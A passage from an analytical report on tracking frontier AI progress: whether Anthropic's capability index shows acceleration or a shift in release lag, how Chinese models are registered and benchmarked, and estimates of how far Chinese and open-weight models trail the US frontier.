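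None of this affects whether the bend was real. A sudden advance by human researchers would raise F just as much as one by AI. Anthropic's reasons also have little to do with the release lag, which could have bent the line without any advance.

### The public index over the same months

A split of Epoch's public record at the same models gives a much smaller change.

| Breakpoint | Public slope before | Public slope after | Public ratio |
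|---|---|---|---|
| Release of Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 12.7 points a year | 16.7 points a year | 1.3 |
| Release of Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 13.1 points a year | 15.0 points a year | 1.1 |

Only five models come after the first breakpoint and three after the second, so ratios this close to 1 are not evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI describes the record since September 2024 as a straight line.

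Mythos Preview is missing from that record, but including it would probably not have changed the conclusion. On 9 April 2026, Epoch's trend line stood at 159.6, with a 90% range of 156.7 to 164.2 for a new record. If Mythos Preview had matched Fable 5's later score of 162.5, it would have been within that range. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also reports that outside estimates put the model on trend on the public index.

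The same model can break Anthropic's trend and fit Epoch's simply because the two trends cover different companies. Anthropic's includes only its own models, whereas Epoch's follows whichever company is in the lead, usually OpenAI. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 was slightly behind the record, so Anthropic could make an unusually large step by its own standards and only just overtake its rivals. The private benchmarks may also be part of the reason.

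Epoch's scores for Anthropic's models support this. A line through the eight successive Anthropic records from June 2024 to Opus 4.6 rises by 14.3 points a year, close to the 13.6 on Anthropic's own index, the AECI. When that line is extended to later dates, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are within about 0.1 points of it, but Fable 5 is 4.4 points above it. The AECI shows much the same pattern, with Opus 4.7 1 point above Anthropic's line and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it. Fable 5 is only about 0.5 points above Epoch's trend line for the whole industry, so the bend produced by Anthropic's strongest models hardly appears in the industry's public frontier.

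### What later Claude models showed

The next releases could not show whether the faster pace would last. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 an AECI of 155.5, between Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Mythos Preview at 158.3. The slope ratio uses only record-setting models, so adding Opus 4.8 left it unchanged, and a high value will stand until the company sets another record.

Anthropic used 11 evaluations for that estimate instead of the usual 25, and *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that all the values on the new chart had shifted slightly. An outsider who joins scores from different system cards into one line will therefore measure some changes in the tests as well as changes in the models.

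By September Anthropic had several new records. Its system card for Mythos 5.1 gives these values, all from one calculation:

| Model | AECI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.5 | 156.3 to 165.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.7 | 157.4 to 167.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 |

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview's jump was "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward". Later models stayed above the old line, but the gap did not grow. From Mythos 5 in June to Mythos 5.1 in September, the AECI rose at about 11 points a year, slightly below the old rate.

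The intervals are much wider than the differences between these models, so they can't show that the rate was exactly the old one. They can rule out the most dramatic readings, though. Starting from 158.3 in April, a slope of 67 points a year, the steepest in the Mythos Preview analysis, would have brought Anthropic to about 185 by September. That is far above the interval for Mythos 5.1. Even the 29 points a year behind the lowest slope ratio would have led to about 170, just above the top of the interval. (The April and September values come from separate calculations, but Anthropic says the resulting shifts are well within its error bars.)

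These scores measure general ability, so faster progress in a narrow field could go unnoticed in them. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release and found that it did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 in a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. METR considered this consistent with an above-trend gain in some skills that matter for AI research, but also thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models on similar tasks. It found Mythos 5.1 still below expert level on work that requires judgement.

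### Was the jump a change in the lag?

A one-off fall in the release lag would also produce a permanent step up followed by the old slope. If a company cuts its lag from eight months to three and keeps it there, the public trend line jumps by five months of progress and then continues at its usual rate. Mythos Preview's 5.8 points equal about five months of progress at Anthropic's earlier rate, so the size alone doesn't rule out a shorter lag.

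A shorter lag between first internal use and release is unlikely to explain the whole jump. Partners got Mythos Preview six weeks after Anthropic's staff did, so Anthropic would have had to hold its earlier models for about six and a half months before release. Because it released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 only ten weeks apart, it would usually have had two or three finished generations waiting.

Opus 4.7 is even better evidence, because it came out nine days after Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to partners and was almost on the old trend line. If Anthropic had begun releasing everything five months sooner, Opus 4.7 should have been above that line too. thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* attributes the jump to Mythos Preview's greater size and suggests that Mythos Preview probably waited longer for evaluation than other models. A longer delay would make the jump look smaller than it was.

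### Telling acceleration from a changing lag

A faster public line can come from faster research, a shorter lag or both. Several observations would help to separate them.

| Observation | If only the lag is shrinking | If internal progress is accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| How long the faster slope lasts | Until the lag stops shrinking, usually within months | As long as the acceleration does |
| Slopes on different tests of the same models | All change by the same factor | Can change by different amounts |
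| The same scores plotted by date of first internal use | Stay on the old line | Bend upwards too |
| Dated snapshots of unreleased models, tested later | Improve at the old rate | Improve faster |

Waiting for more data is the easiest check, and it has already ruled out a shrinking lag as the whole explanation for the 2024 speed-up. But it takes many months, and the question may matter most during that time. Comparing trends across several benchmarks is quicker, but it works only if models don't score too close to 100% on them and developers haven't trained specially for one of them.

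The most direct solution would be to plot models by the date of their first internal use, which removes the lag between internal use and release from the chart. Anthropic published this date for Mythos Preview. Trackers would need it for every record-setting model, because mixing internal dates with release dates would create a false bend in the trend. Developers could presumably publish these dates with little downside, since a date reveals little about how a model works. This method would still miss models that developers never disclose.

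Evidence that doesn't depend on releases is also useful. Todd suggests looking at the price of computing power, which might rise if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips. Many other things affect that price, so it can only be supporting evidence. Companies' internal measures of research speed would be better. Anthropic saw no clear sign of dramatic acceleration in its internal measures by September, but it left many of them out of the public version of its Risk Report and warned that they would be slow to show a very recent change.

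The hardest case to detect is internal progress speeding up while the lag grows. If internal models improved at 28 points a year and the lag grew by half a month each month, the public line would rise by 28 × 0.5, or 14 points a year. Over six months, the lag would grow by only three months, for example from three to six. The public chart would look normal even though the internal frontier's lead over it had grown by 7 points.

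## Chinese-language sources and benchmarks

Unlike the private models in the previous sections, many Chinese models are open to the public, but English-language trackers can still overlook them because much of the information about them is in Chinese. ByteDance's Doubao is 豆包 in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen is 通义千问, and Moonshot, the company that makes Kimi, is 月之暗面. Epoch AI's automated search may not find a model that the Chinese press mentions only by its Chinese name.

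### The official registry

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, or 国家网信办), the country's internet regulator, publishes lists of the generative AI services that companies offer to the public. A company with its own service must file it with the CAC, a process called 备案 (*beian*). If a product only calls a model that someone else has already filed, its owner completes a simpler registration, 登记 (*dengji*), with a local office. By 31 October 2026, the CAC had recorded a total of 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

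The duty applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The rules don't define that phrase, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that in practice it covers all public-facing AI services in China. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies in Guangzhou from 广州市工业和信息化局, explains that an application to file a model goes first to the provincial office, which passes it to the CAC.

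The distinction between a new service and an application of an existing one is unclear. According to Mondaq's legal analysis *企业AI备案了吗*, if a company writes prompts for a filed model or connects it to a document library, the result usually still counts as an application. If the company retrains the model substantially, it may have to file the result as a separate service, but no published rule specifies how much retraining triggers this requirement.

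The published lists give little detail. The CAC also keeps an older register of algorithms, which includes recommendation systems as well as generative AI. Each public entry lists the algorithm's name, category and main purpose, the company and product it belongs to, and its filing number. The CAC releases the entries in batches of Word documents, with no website for searching them. Pi and colleagues compiled the batches up to November 2025 and counted 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations. Of these organisations, 76% had only one entry.

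The information the CAC doesn't publish would be more useful to a tracker. For instance, companies must report their monthly active users, and a tracker could use those figures to settle many doubtful cases under Epoch AI's rule for notable models. Developers of large models also submit their test sets and data-labelling rules, but Pi and colleagues doubt that officials can fully verify so much material.

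An entry can still be an early clue. DeepSeek first appeared in the register in June 2024, seven months before the launch that made it famous. The entry doesn't show that the famous model existed by then, because a company can file an early system and release a better one later. The number of entries is also a weak indicator of a company's strength. DeepSeek had two, compared with 33 for Tencent and 23 for ByteDance.

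### What the registry can't count

ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that the CAC registry lists services, so its total equals neither the number of models nor the number of companies. Three recent entries are the phone assistants YOYO Claw from Honor, miclaw from Xiaomi and 階躍終端AI from StepFun, according to 經濟通's *網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026). The maintainers of a tracker with one row per model would need to find out which model each assistant runs on. The CAC requires products to display the name and filing number of the model they use, so a patient reader can often trace a product to its model.

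Other counts of Chinese models are much higher. *中國大模型正躋身全球第一梯隊* (中評社, 2025), a Chinese news agency article, relays the claim that China had released 1,509 large models by July 2025, or 40% of the world's total. The registry had 439 services at the end of June 2025. The larger figure implies about 3,770 large models worldwide, slightly more than Epoch's entire database held in late 2026, even though that database includes small models and goes back decades. The 1,509 count must be based on a much looser definition, perhaps one that counts every size and version of a model separately.

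Faster growth in the registry also does not necessarily mean that Chinese developers are producing models faster. The registry had 748 filed services at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and 868 by the end of April 2026, an increase of 30 a month. From May to October it grew by about 63 a month. In April the CAC had begun a crackdown in which failure to file was an early target, and Mondaq reports that the first phase dealt with more than 14,000 offending websites, apps and AI agents. Some of the new entries are therefore probably services that companies were already running. Subsidies may also add to the total, since Shenzhen offers up to a million yuan for each algorithm a company registers.

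A model need not appear in the registry if it is not offered to the Chinese public. Article 2 of 国家网信办's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the interim rules behind the registry, exempts companies, universities and other institutions that develop or use generative AI without providing a service to the public in China. A question-answering tool that only a company's own employees can use is generally exempt too. Outsiders would therefore learn nothing from the registry about any Chinese equivalent of Anthropic's Model 2, a research prototype or a model sold only abroad.

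### Company reports, procurement notices and the press

Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu are listed in Hong Kong and report to investors in English as well as Chinese, and Chinese developers of open-weight models usually write their technical reports in English. Chinese-language sources matter more for closed models, about which the Chinese press may have the only details. 中評社, for instance, reports that Baidu's Ernie 5.0 has 2.4 trillion parameters. Estimating training compute also requires the amount of training text and, for the many large models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the number used per token.

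Procurement notices could reveal models that are missing from the registry. Chinese public bodies announce many of their purchases, and a notice may name the buyer, the supplier, the price and sometimes the model. A hospital's internal diagnostic assistant could appear in a notice even though it isn't available to the public. However, secret purchases won't appear, and a notice proves only that somebody bought a system, not how well it works.

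The technology press is fast but makes mistakes. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary in a Chinese technology outlet, covers Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. The summary for 9–15 November calls Kimi K3.1 Pro, in 24th place, the highest-ranked Chinese model on the overall board, but its own table lists the older Kimi K3 in 20th. A tracker can use such articles to learn that a model exists, but should take the numbers from the original source.

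### Chinese benchmarks

Two of the best-known Chinese benchmarks, C-Eval and CMMLU, are sets of multiple-choice exam questions from 2023. Researchers, mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tsinghua University, built C-Eval, which has nearly 14,000 questions in 52 subjects, at levels from middle school to professional qualifications. They kept the answers to the main test private, so developers have to submit their models' answers for marking. CMMLU covers 67 subjects, including some where the right answer applies only in China, such as traffic rules. Anyone can download its questions and answers.

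Both sets are fixed, and leading models were already scoring around 90% on them by early 2025. They are therefore of little use for comparing the best models of late 2026, though they may still be useful for small ones.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, whose software is free for others to use, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence runs FlagEval. Both platforms run many benchmarks, including many public question sets, and their operators can add new tests when old ones become too easy. A model's rank on either platform depends on which tests the operator has chosen at the time, so readers comparing ranks from different dates should first check that the tests are the same.

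SuperCLUE keeps up with new models better. It is a media outlet that specialises in testing models in Chinese, and it also ranks them on controlling robots, according to 聯合新聞網's *機器人大腦評測榜單揭曉 阿里、中興並列全球第三*. Its general test of November 2026 covered 19 models and five tasks: programming by AI agents, mathematical reasoning, handling very long texts, following precise instructions, and avoiding made-up facts. HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first with 73.62 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol with 71.76. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best Chinese model with 61.46.

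Gemini 4 Argon scored 95.63 on the long-text task, which leaves little room for improvement. If the total is a simple average of the five tasks, Gemini averaged only about 50 in programming and mathematics, so those two tasks still have plenty of room to tell strong models apart.

SuperCLUE changes its tasks between rounds, which keeps the test fresh but makes scores hard to compare across rounds. HK01's *最新AI評測出爐* reports that an earlier round in 2026 had 492 questions across six tasks, including scientific reasoning and code generation. In that round, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro was almost level with DeepSeek V4 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max at the top of the Chinese group. In November its successor, Seed 2.1 Pro, scored 42.06, more than 19 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. ByteDance may have fallen behind, or the new tasks may suit its model less well.

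SuperCLUE treats models that score within one point of each other as tied, but larger gaps can also be due to chance. On a test of 492 questions marked right or wrong, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so models two or three points apart could easily be equally good.

Some academic rankings are informative about 2025 but almost useless for late 2026. LLMEval's *Leaderboard* has 220,000 questions in 13 disciplines and covers about 60 models over 30 months. A developer would find it hard to train a model on that many answers. But the top three models all came out in the first half of 2025: ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro (93.67), DeepSeek-R1 (91.23) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (91.07).

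*大语言模型推理能力榜*, by 蒋, 鲁 and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, also ranked Doubao 1.5 Pro first, this time for reasoning in Chinese, with GPT-5 second. They tested GPT-5 in automatic mode, which doesn't always apply the model's full reasoning, so a stronger setting might have reversed the order. Still, two separate teams ranked what appears to be the same closed ByteDance model first, and someone who followed only English-language trackers could easily have missed it.

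### Checking one ranking against English-language trackers

SuperCLUE's November ranking is recent enough to compare with trackers outside China. HK01 names 16 of the 19 models and gives scores for eight, too few for a complete top ten but enough to show the order of the main Chinese models. The table sets seven of them beside two other rankings. The Arena ratings are for front-end programming (building the visible part of a website) in the week of 9–15 November. The Artificial Analysis index figures are those Xiaomi cited in September, according to SiliconANGLE. A dash means the relevant report gave no figure.

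| Model | Developer | SuperCLUE | Arena, front-end | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 61.46 | 1,687 | 44 (for the older Kimi K3) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, version 1017 | DeepSeek | 58.95 | 1,664 | – |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 50.66 | – | 45 |
| Qwen3.8 Max, version 0902 | Alibaba | 42 to 51 | 1,676 | – |
| Hy4 Preview | Tencent | 42 to 51 | 1,632 | – |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro, version 260915 | ByteDance | 42.06 | – | – |
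| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 34.57 | 1,625 | 46.3 |

Epoch's ECI table of 1 September predates at least three of these models, whose version numbers (0902, 260915 and 1017) look like dates from 2 September onward. The table does include Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which are older versions of two others. Epoch AI lists GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model released on 16 June 2026. Someone checking a tracker for "Kimi" or "GLM" would find both names, but the versions in the Chinese ranking are newer and probably better.

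Closed models are more likely to be permanently missing, because testers usually have to go through the developer to use them. This is especially awkward for METR, whose tasks are private. Xiaomi's September comparison covered only open-weight models, so it can't show whether Artificial Analysis had also scored the closed ones.

Arena is a better guide to which closed developers are hard to see from outside China. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all had models on its front-end board in mid-November. Baidu's Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview was rated 1,668, roughly level with DeepSeek's model, yet HK01 mentions no Baidu model in SuperCLUE's ranking. Chinese leaderboards can also have gaps in their coverage of Chinese companies.

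The clearest gap is in the coverage of ByteDance. IT之家 lists none of ByteDance's language models on Arena's overall or front-end boards for that week, but it lists two of the company's video generators in sixth and seventh place on the video board. The language models may have ranked too low for IT之家 to list, or Arena may not have included them. A reader who relied on Arena might think ByteDance is mainly a video company, but SuperCLUE placed its language model among the leading Chinese models earlier in the year.

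The rankings disagree because they test different things, and the country they come from seems to matter less. SuperCLUE and Arena put the Chinese models in a similar order, with Kimi K3.1 Pro first and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro last, below the cheaper MiMo-V2.6-Flash. On the Artificial Analysis index, however, MiMo-V2.6-Pro was slightly ahead of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. A tracker that included only one of these three rankings would have shown Xiaomi as either China's leading open-weight developer or one of the weaker ones, depending on which ranking it used.

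None of the seven models came close to the top of SuperCLUE's ranking, so omitting them all would probably distort a tracker's count of Chinese models and its estimate of China's lag, but not its record of the highest score.

The comparison also went out of date quickly. Two weeks later, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) listed a new Alibaba model, Qwen4 Max, in ninth place on the front-end board. Its rating of 1,752 was 69 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro's and within the margin of error of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol's.

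### Leaked questions and interested examiners

A model can do well on a public test because its training data included the questions. CMMLU is fully exposed to this problem. C-Eval keeps its answers private, but this offers only partial protection because many of its questions come from practice exams on the web, where answers may also be available. New questions are safer. 蒋, 鲁 and colleagues (2026), in *多模态大模型图像理解能力年度报告（2026）*, wrote an original set to prevent cheating when they tested how well 28 models understand images. But if such questions are kept private, outsiders can't check whether they are fair or whether the marking is right.

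Their test's overall score also needs careful interpretation because it combines image recognition, visual reasoning, judgement of artistic quality, and safety. Foreign models were clearly better at logical reasoning, while Chinese models did very well on safety and compliance in Chinese settings. China requires AI services to respect "core socialist values", as ABC Color notes, so Chinese developers have a strong reason to train for compliance. A tracker of ability should use the reasoning scores and leave out the compliance scores.

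The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which runs OpenCompass, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which runs FlagEval, also train their own models. A ranking that puts the operator's model near the top would need independent confirmation, although nothing here shows that either has favoured its own models. The same caution applies to Xiaomi's claim about MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

### Translations

English versions of this material can introduce errors that the original doesn't have. For example, they use inconsistent terms for the two parts of the registry. In July 2025, MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) used "registered" for services that had completed the full filing. Six months later, MLex used "filing" for those services and "registered" for applications that call a filed model, of which there were 435. A reader who compared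 the two "registered" figures would think the registry had shrunk by four, when the number of filed services had risen from 439 to 748. Pi and colleagues use "Beian" for both procedures, which can cause the same confusion.

Several organisations translate or summarise Chinese documents for English readers. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* summarises the CAC's notices and reports that 48 services completed their filing in January and February 2026. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translates whole documents, such as *Cybersecurity Technology*, China's national safety standard for generative AI services. A note with the translation explains how the final text differs from an earlier draft. The translators doubt that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures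 while Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

Stanford University's DigiChina project and the website China Law Translate have translated many of the laws. Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese articles and essays about AI in his newsletter *ChinAI*, and Concordia AI covers Chinese safety research and policy in its newsletter *AI Safety in China*.

These projects are more useful for understanding Chinese policy than for finding missing models, because few people want to read a translated list of a thousand product names. A tracker could find missing models itself by downloading the CAC's Word files, matching the company names against its own database, and having a Chinese speaker research the unmatched companies.

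## How coverage affects estimates of China's distance from the frontier

Estimates of how far China trails the United States compare the best American model with the best Chinese model that a tracker lists. Missing Chinese models can therefore distort these estimates, even though they hardly affect the tracker's record score. Estimates for 2026 range from about two to ten months. Missing models account for part of that range, but the choice of tests probably accounts for more.

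### The estimates for 2026

Estimates differ widely on how far DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, was behind the frontier. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, evaluated it that month and put it about 8 months behind, level with OpenAI's GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, it looked as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. But DeepSeek's own paper, as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, acknowledged a gap of "approximately 3 to 6 months".

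All of these figures describe the same model, so missing models can't explain the disagreement. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and committed to them in advance. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics competitions, but it trailed on PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, with 44% to Opus 4.6's 60%. It also trailed on the semi-private version of ARC-AGI-2's visual puzzles, with 46% to Opus 4.6's 63%.

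Other private tests show the same pattern. Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly 8 to 10 months on the eight private tests and by 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model doing so. Hosting may explain some of the difference, since the outside companies that run Chinese models for private tests may make them slightly worse. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro on servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

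Epoch AI's four-month estimate for open-weight models is at the low end partly because of its lenient matching rule. A stricter rule gives six months.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, has had the most independent testing:

- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cybersecurity it was similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months older.
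- Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also found that it took six months to pass GPT-5.2, using four different benchmarks of work by AI agents. They write for SemiAnalysis, an analyst firm.
- UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found gaps of 4 months on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and almost 7 months on a simulated attack on a company network.
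- Z.ai itself placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would make the gap two months at most.

UK AISI estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier overall. On the simulated network, however, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not itself at the frontier. V4 Pro's gap on that test must therefore have been more than seven months.

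The most recent of these government evaluations gives no figure in months. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested the cybersecurity skills of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, before its weights were public, and could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted it. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average. But on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues used, Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5, which was only five weeks older, though they still preferred Fable for their daily work.

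| Estimate | Models behind | Test | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | Best open-weight models | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Nine benchmarks in four fields | 6 overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
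| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 | Four agent benchmarks | 4.8 and 6 |

The date of a test also matters, because the gap is smallest on the day a strong Chinese model comes out and grows until the next one does. On 16 June, GLM-5.2 matched an American model that was six months old. By 15 July, the day before Kimi K3 came out, that American model was seven months old. CAISI and UK AISI measure the gap at the Chinese model's release, which gives the smallest value. Epoch averages the gap over every day in its period, so its estimate includes the growth between releases.

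Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which is even harder to interpret. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) relays an October estimate from Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese models were 3% behind. The estimate uses one benchmark, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave the leading Chinese model 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, a difference of 28%. Converting either percentage into months requires knowing how fast the top score on that test rises.

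For general ability in 2026, six to eight months seems a better summary than four. That range fits Epoch's stricter rule and both of CAISI's overall results. Tom's Hardware also reports a later Epoch estimate of a six- to seven-month gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and itself forecasts that the gap could reach nine months if American companies make their models harder to copy.

### Chinese models and open-weight models

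Several of these estimates are about open-weight models, but news reports often treat them as estimates for China. Tom's Hardware, for instance, cites Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind, then discusses how much further Chinese models might fall behind. Open-weight and Chinese models overlap heavily because, as Epoch AI notes, nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight while the leading American ones are closed. But Alibaba sells some closed models, and OpenAI and Meta have released open-weight ones.

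Before 2025, Chinese models were much further behind the frontier than open-weight models as a group. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It found an average gap of only three months for open-weight models from any country between January 2023 and October 2025. Meta's Llama models probably account for much of the difference, since they kept the open-weight group fairly close to the leaders in 2023 and 2024. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, counting only Chinese open models makes the gap notably larger before July 2024 and hardly changes it afterwards.

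The rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another can also add months to the estimated gap. Epoch's comparison of the two countries treats models within one ECI point of each other as equal. In Epoch's later table, DeepSeek-V3.2 is 0.8 points below OpenAI's o3, so by this rule it caught up when it was released in December 2025, seven and a half months after o3. If a model must score higher than o3 to catch up, Kimi K2.5 qualifies, but it was released in late January 2026, more than nine months after o3.

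In 2026 the open-weight group was a much better proxy for China. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 an ECI of 151.6, compared with 140.8 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. But the group still leaves out closed Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which customers could use only through Alibaba's service, scored 149.1 at the end of March, almost a point above the open-weight Kimi K2.5. Z.ai released GLM-5.1, which scored 149.9, a week later, so the error in this case was small and brief.

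A change in company policy could again separate open-weight models from Chinese models. If Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai stopped publishing their weights, the open-weight gap would grow even if Chinese models kept improving at the same speed. If an American company published the weights of its best model, the open-weight gap would disappear without any progress in China.

### Epoch's study of training compute

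Epoch AI has also compared how fast developers in China and elsewhere increased their training compute. It started from its database, which contained 2,361 models on 7 January 2025. It used the full database because Chinese models had been less likely to qualify as notable. A model counted as Chinese if at least one of its developers had its headquarters in mainland China. By this rule, NVILA 8B, which Nvidia and several American universities built with Tsinghua University, is Chinese.

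Epoch then narrowed the list in steps:

1. It estimated compute from benchmark scores for 11 important models that lacked a figure, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
2. It dropped models that still had no compute figure or no date, which left 485 Chinese models and 1,748 others.
3. It removed two unusually large game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and models that somebody had only fine-tuned from an existing one.
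4. In each group, it kept the models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out.
5. From those, it kept language and multimodal models released since 2018.

This left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. Since late 2021, training compute had grown by a factor of 2.9 a year in the Chinese group and 4.8 in the other. At its own growth rate, the Chinese trend would have needed about two years to reach the other trend's January 2025 level, which implies roughly an eightfold difference in compute. The gap is shorter when measured backwards, because the other group had been growing faster and had passed the Chinese group's January 2025 level only about 16 months earlier. With a different way of choosing the trend lines, the Chinese growth factor rises to 3.5 a year and the two-year gap falls to a year and a half.

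Epoch acknowledges that its coverage of Chinese models may be worse because its staff find it harder to discover models through Chinese documents and websites, but it believes the problem is limited at the frontier. It doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that the study counts only the ten largest models, so Epoch could miss hundreds of small Chinese models without affecting the result. Very large models are much less likely than small ones to go unnoticed, because they are expensive to train and their developers usually want customers and investors to hear about them.

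The missing models would also have to be very large to explain the difference in growth. At growth rates of 2.9 and 4.8, the two groups grow apart by a factor of about five from October 2021 to January 2025. For the rates to be equal, Epoch would have to have missed Chinese models about five times as large as those it found at the end of the period, and none at the start. It seems unlikely that Epoch missed a whole group of models in this way.

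Epoch also repeated the analysis with only the single largest model at each time and got rates of 3.1 in China and 4.2 elsewhere. China's rate is still lower, but this result is more fragile, because hidden Chinese models only 2.7 times as large would remove the difference. One closed model can make a difference about that large: Epoch's estimate for Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max, from later in 2025, is 2.6 times its estimate for Kimi K2.5, although Epoch labels the Qwen3-Max figure only "speculative".

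Epoch's argument is therefore fairly strong for models nobody found, but weaker for well-known models whose compute is secret. Both of the imputed models that Epoch names are American. If it made fewer such estimates for closed Chinese models, the Chinese trend line is too low. Epoch says its 11 estimates did not noticeably change the results, which suggests that a few more would not have mattered much either.

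Repeating the study in 2026 could produce the opposite error. Epoch AI's table has a compute figure for Kimi K2.5 but none for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without new estimates for these models, an analyst would understate the American companies' compute.

### The direction of each bias

| Source of error | Effect on China's apparent gap |
|---|---|
| Untested closed Chinese models | Too large if one of them is better than the best tested model |
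| Unreleased Chinese models | Too large |
| Poor hosting or prompting of Chinese models | Too large |
| Unreleased American models | Too small |
| Training aimed at public benchmarks | Too small if Chinese developers do more of it |
| Safeguards that lower American scores | Too small unless the tester turns them off |
| Undisclosed training compute | Either way, in comparisons of compute |

The few scores that exist for closed Chinese models suggest a small error, but they can be very uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 159.4, about twice as wide as the one for the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking. At 14 points a year, that interval covers almost 17 months of progress.

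Prompting can also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics when CAISI tested it without the prompt that Z.ai recommends. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't try to get the best possible performance from them.

Unreleased American models affect a gap measured in points differently from one measured in months. The gap in points compares each country's best public model today, so it is too small whenever an American company is holding back something better. The gap in months depends on when an American model first reached China's current level. GLM-5.2 is about as good as GPT-5.2, so its six-month gap would be the same however many stronger models Anthropic or OpenAI kept private in June 2026. That gap would be too short only if an American company had a model as good as GPT-5.2 well before GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025.

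CAISI's results include a restricted American model, Claude Mythos Preview, so readers can compare the gap in points with and without it. On the test of browser flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, GPT-5.5, the best of the publicly available models CAISI tested, scored 40.7, and Mythos Preview scored 57.2. Including Mythos Preview nearly doubles the gap, from 19 points to 36. On PortBench, it scored only 2 points more than GPT-5.5, so leaving it out would hardly change the gap. CAISI had turned off the system-level safeguards on the American models, so the public versions might have scored lower.

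### When both sides hold models back

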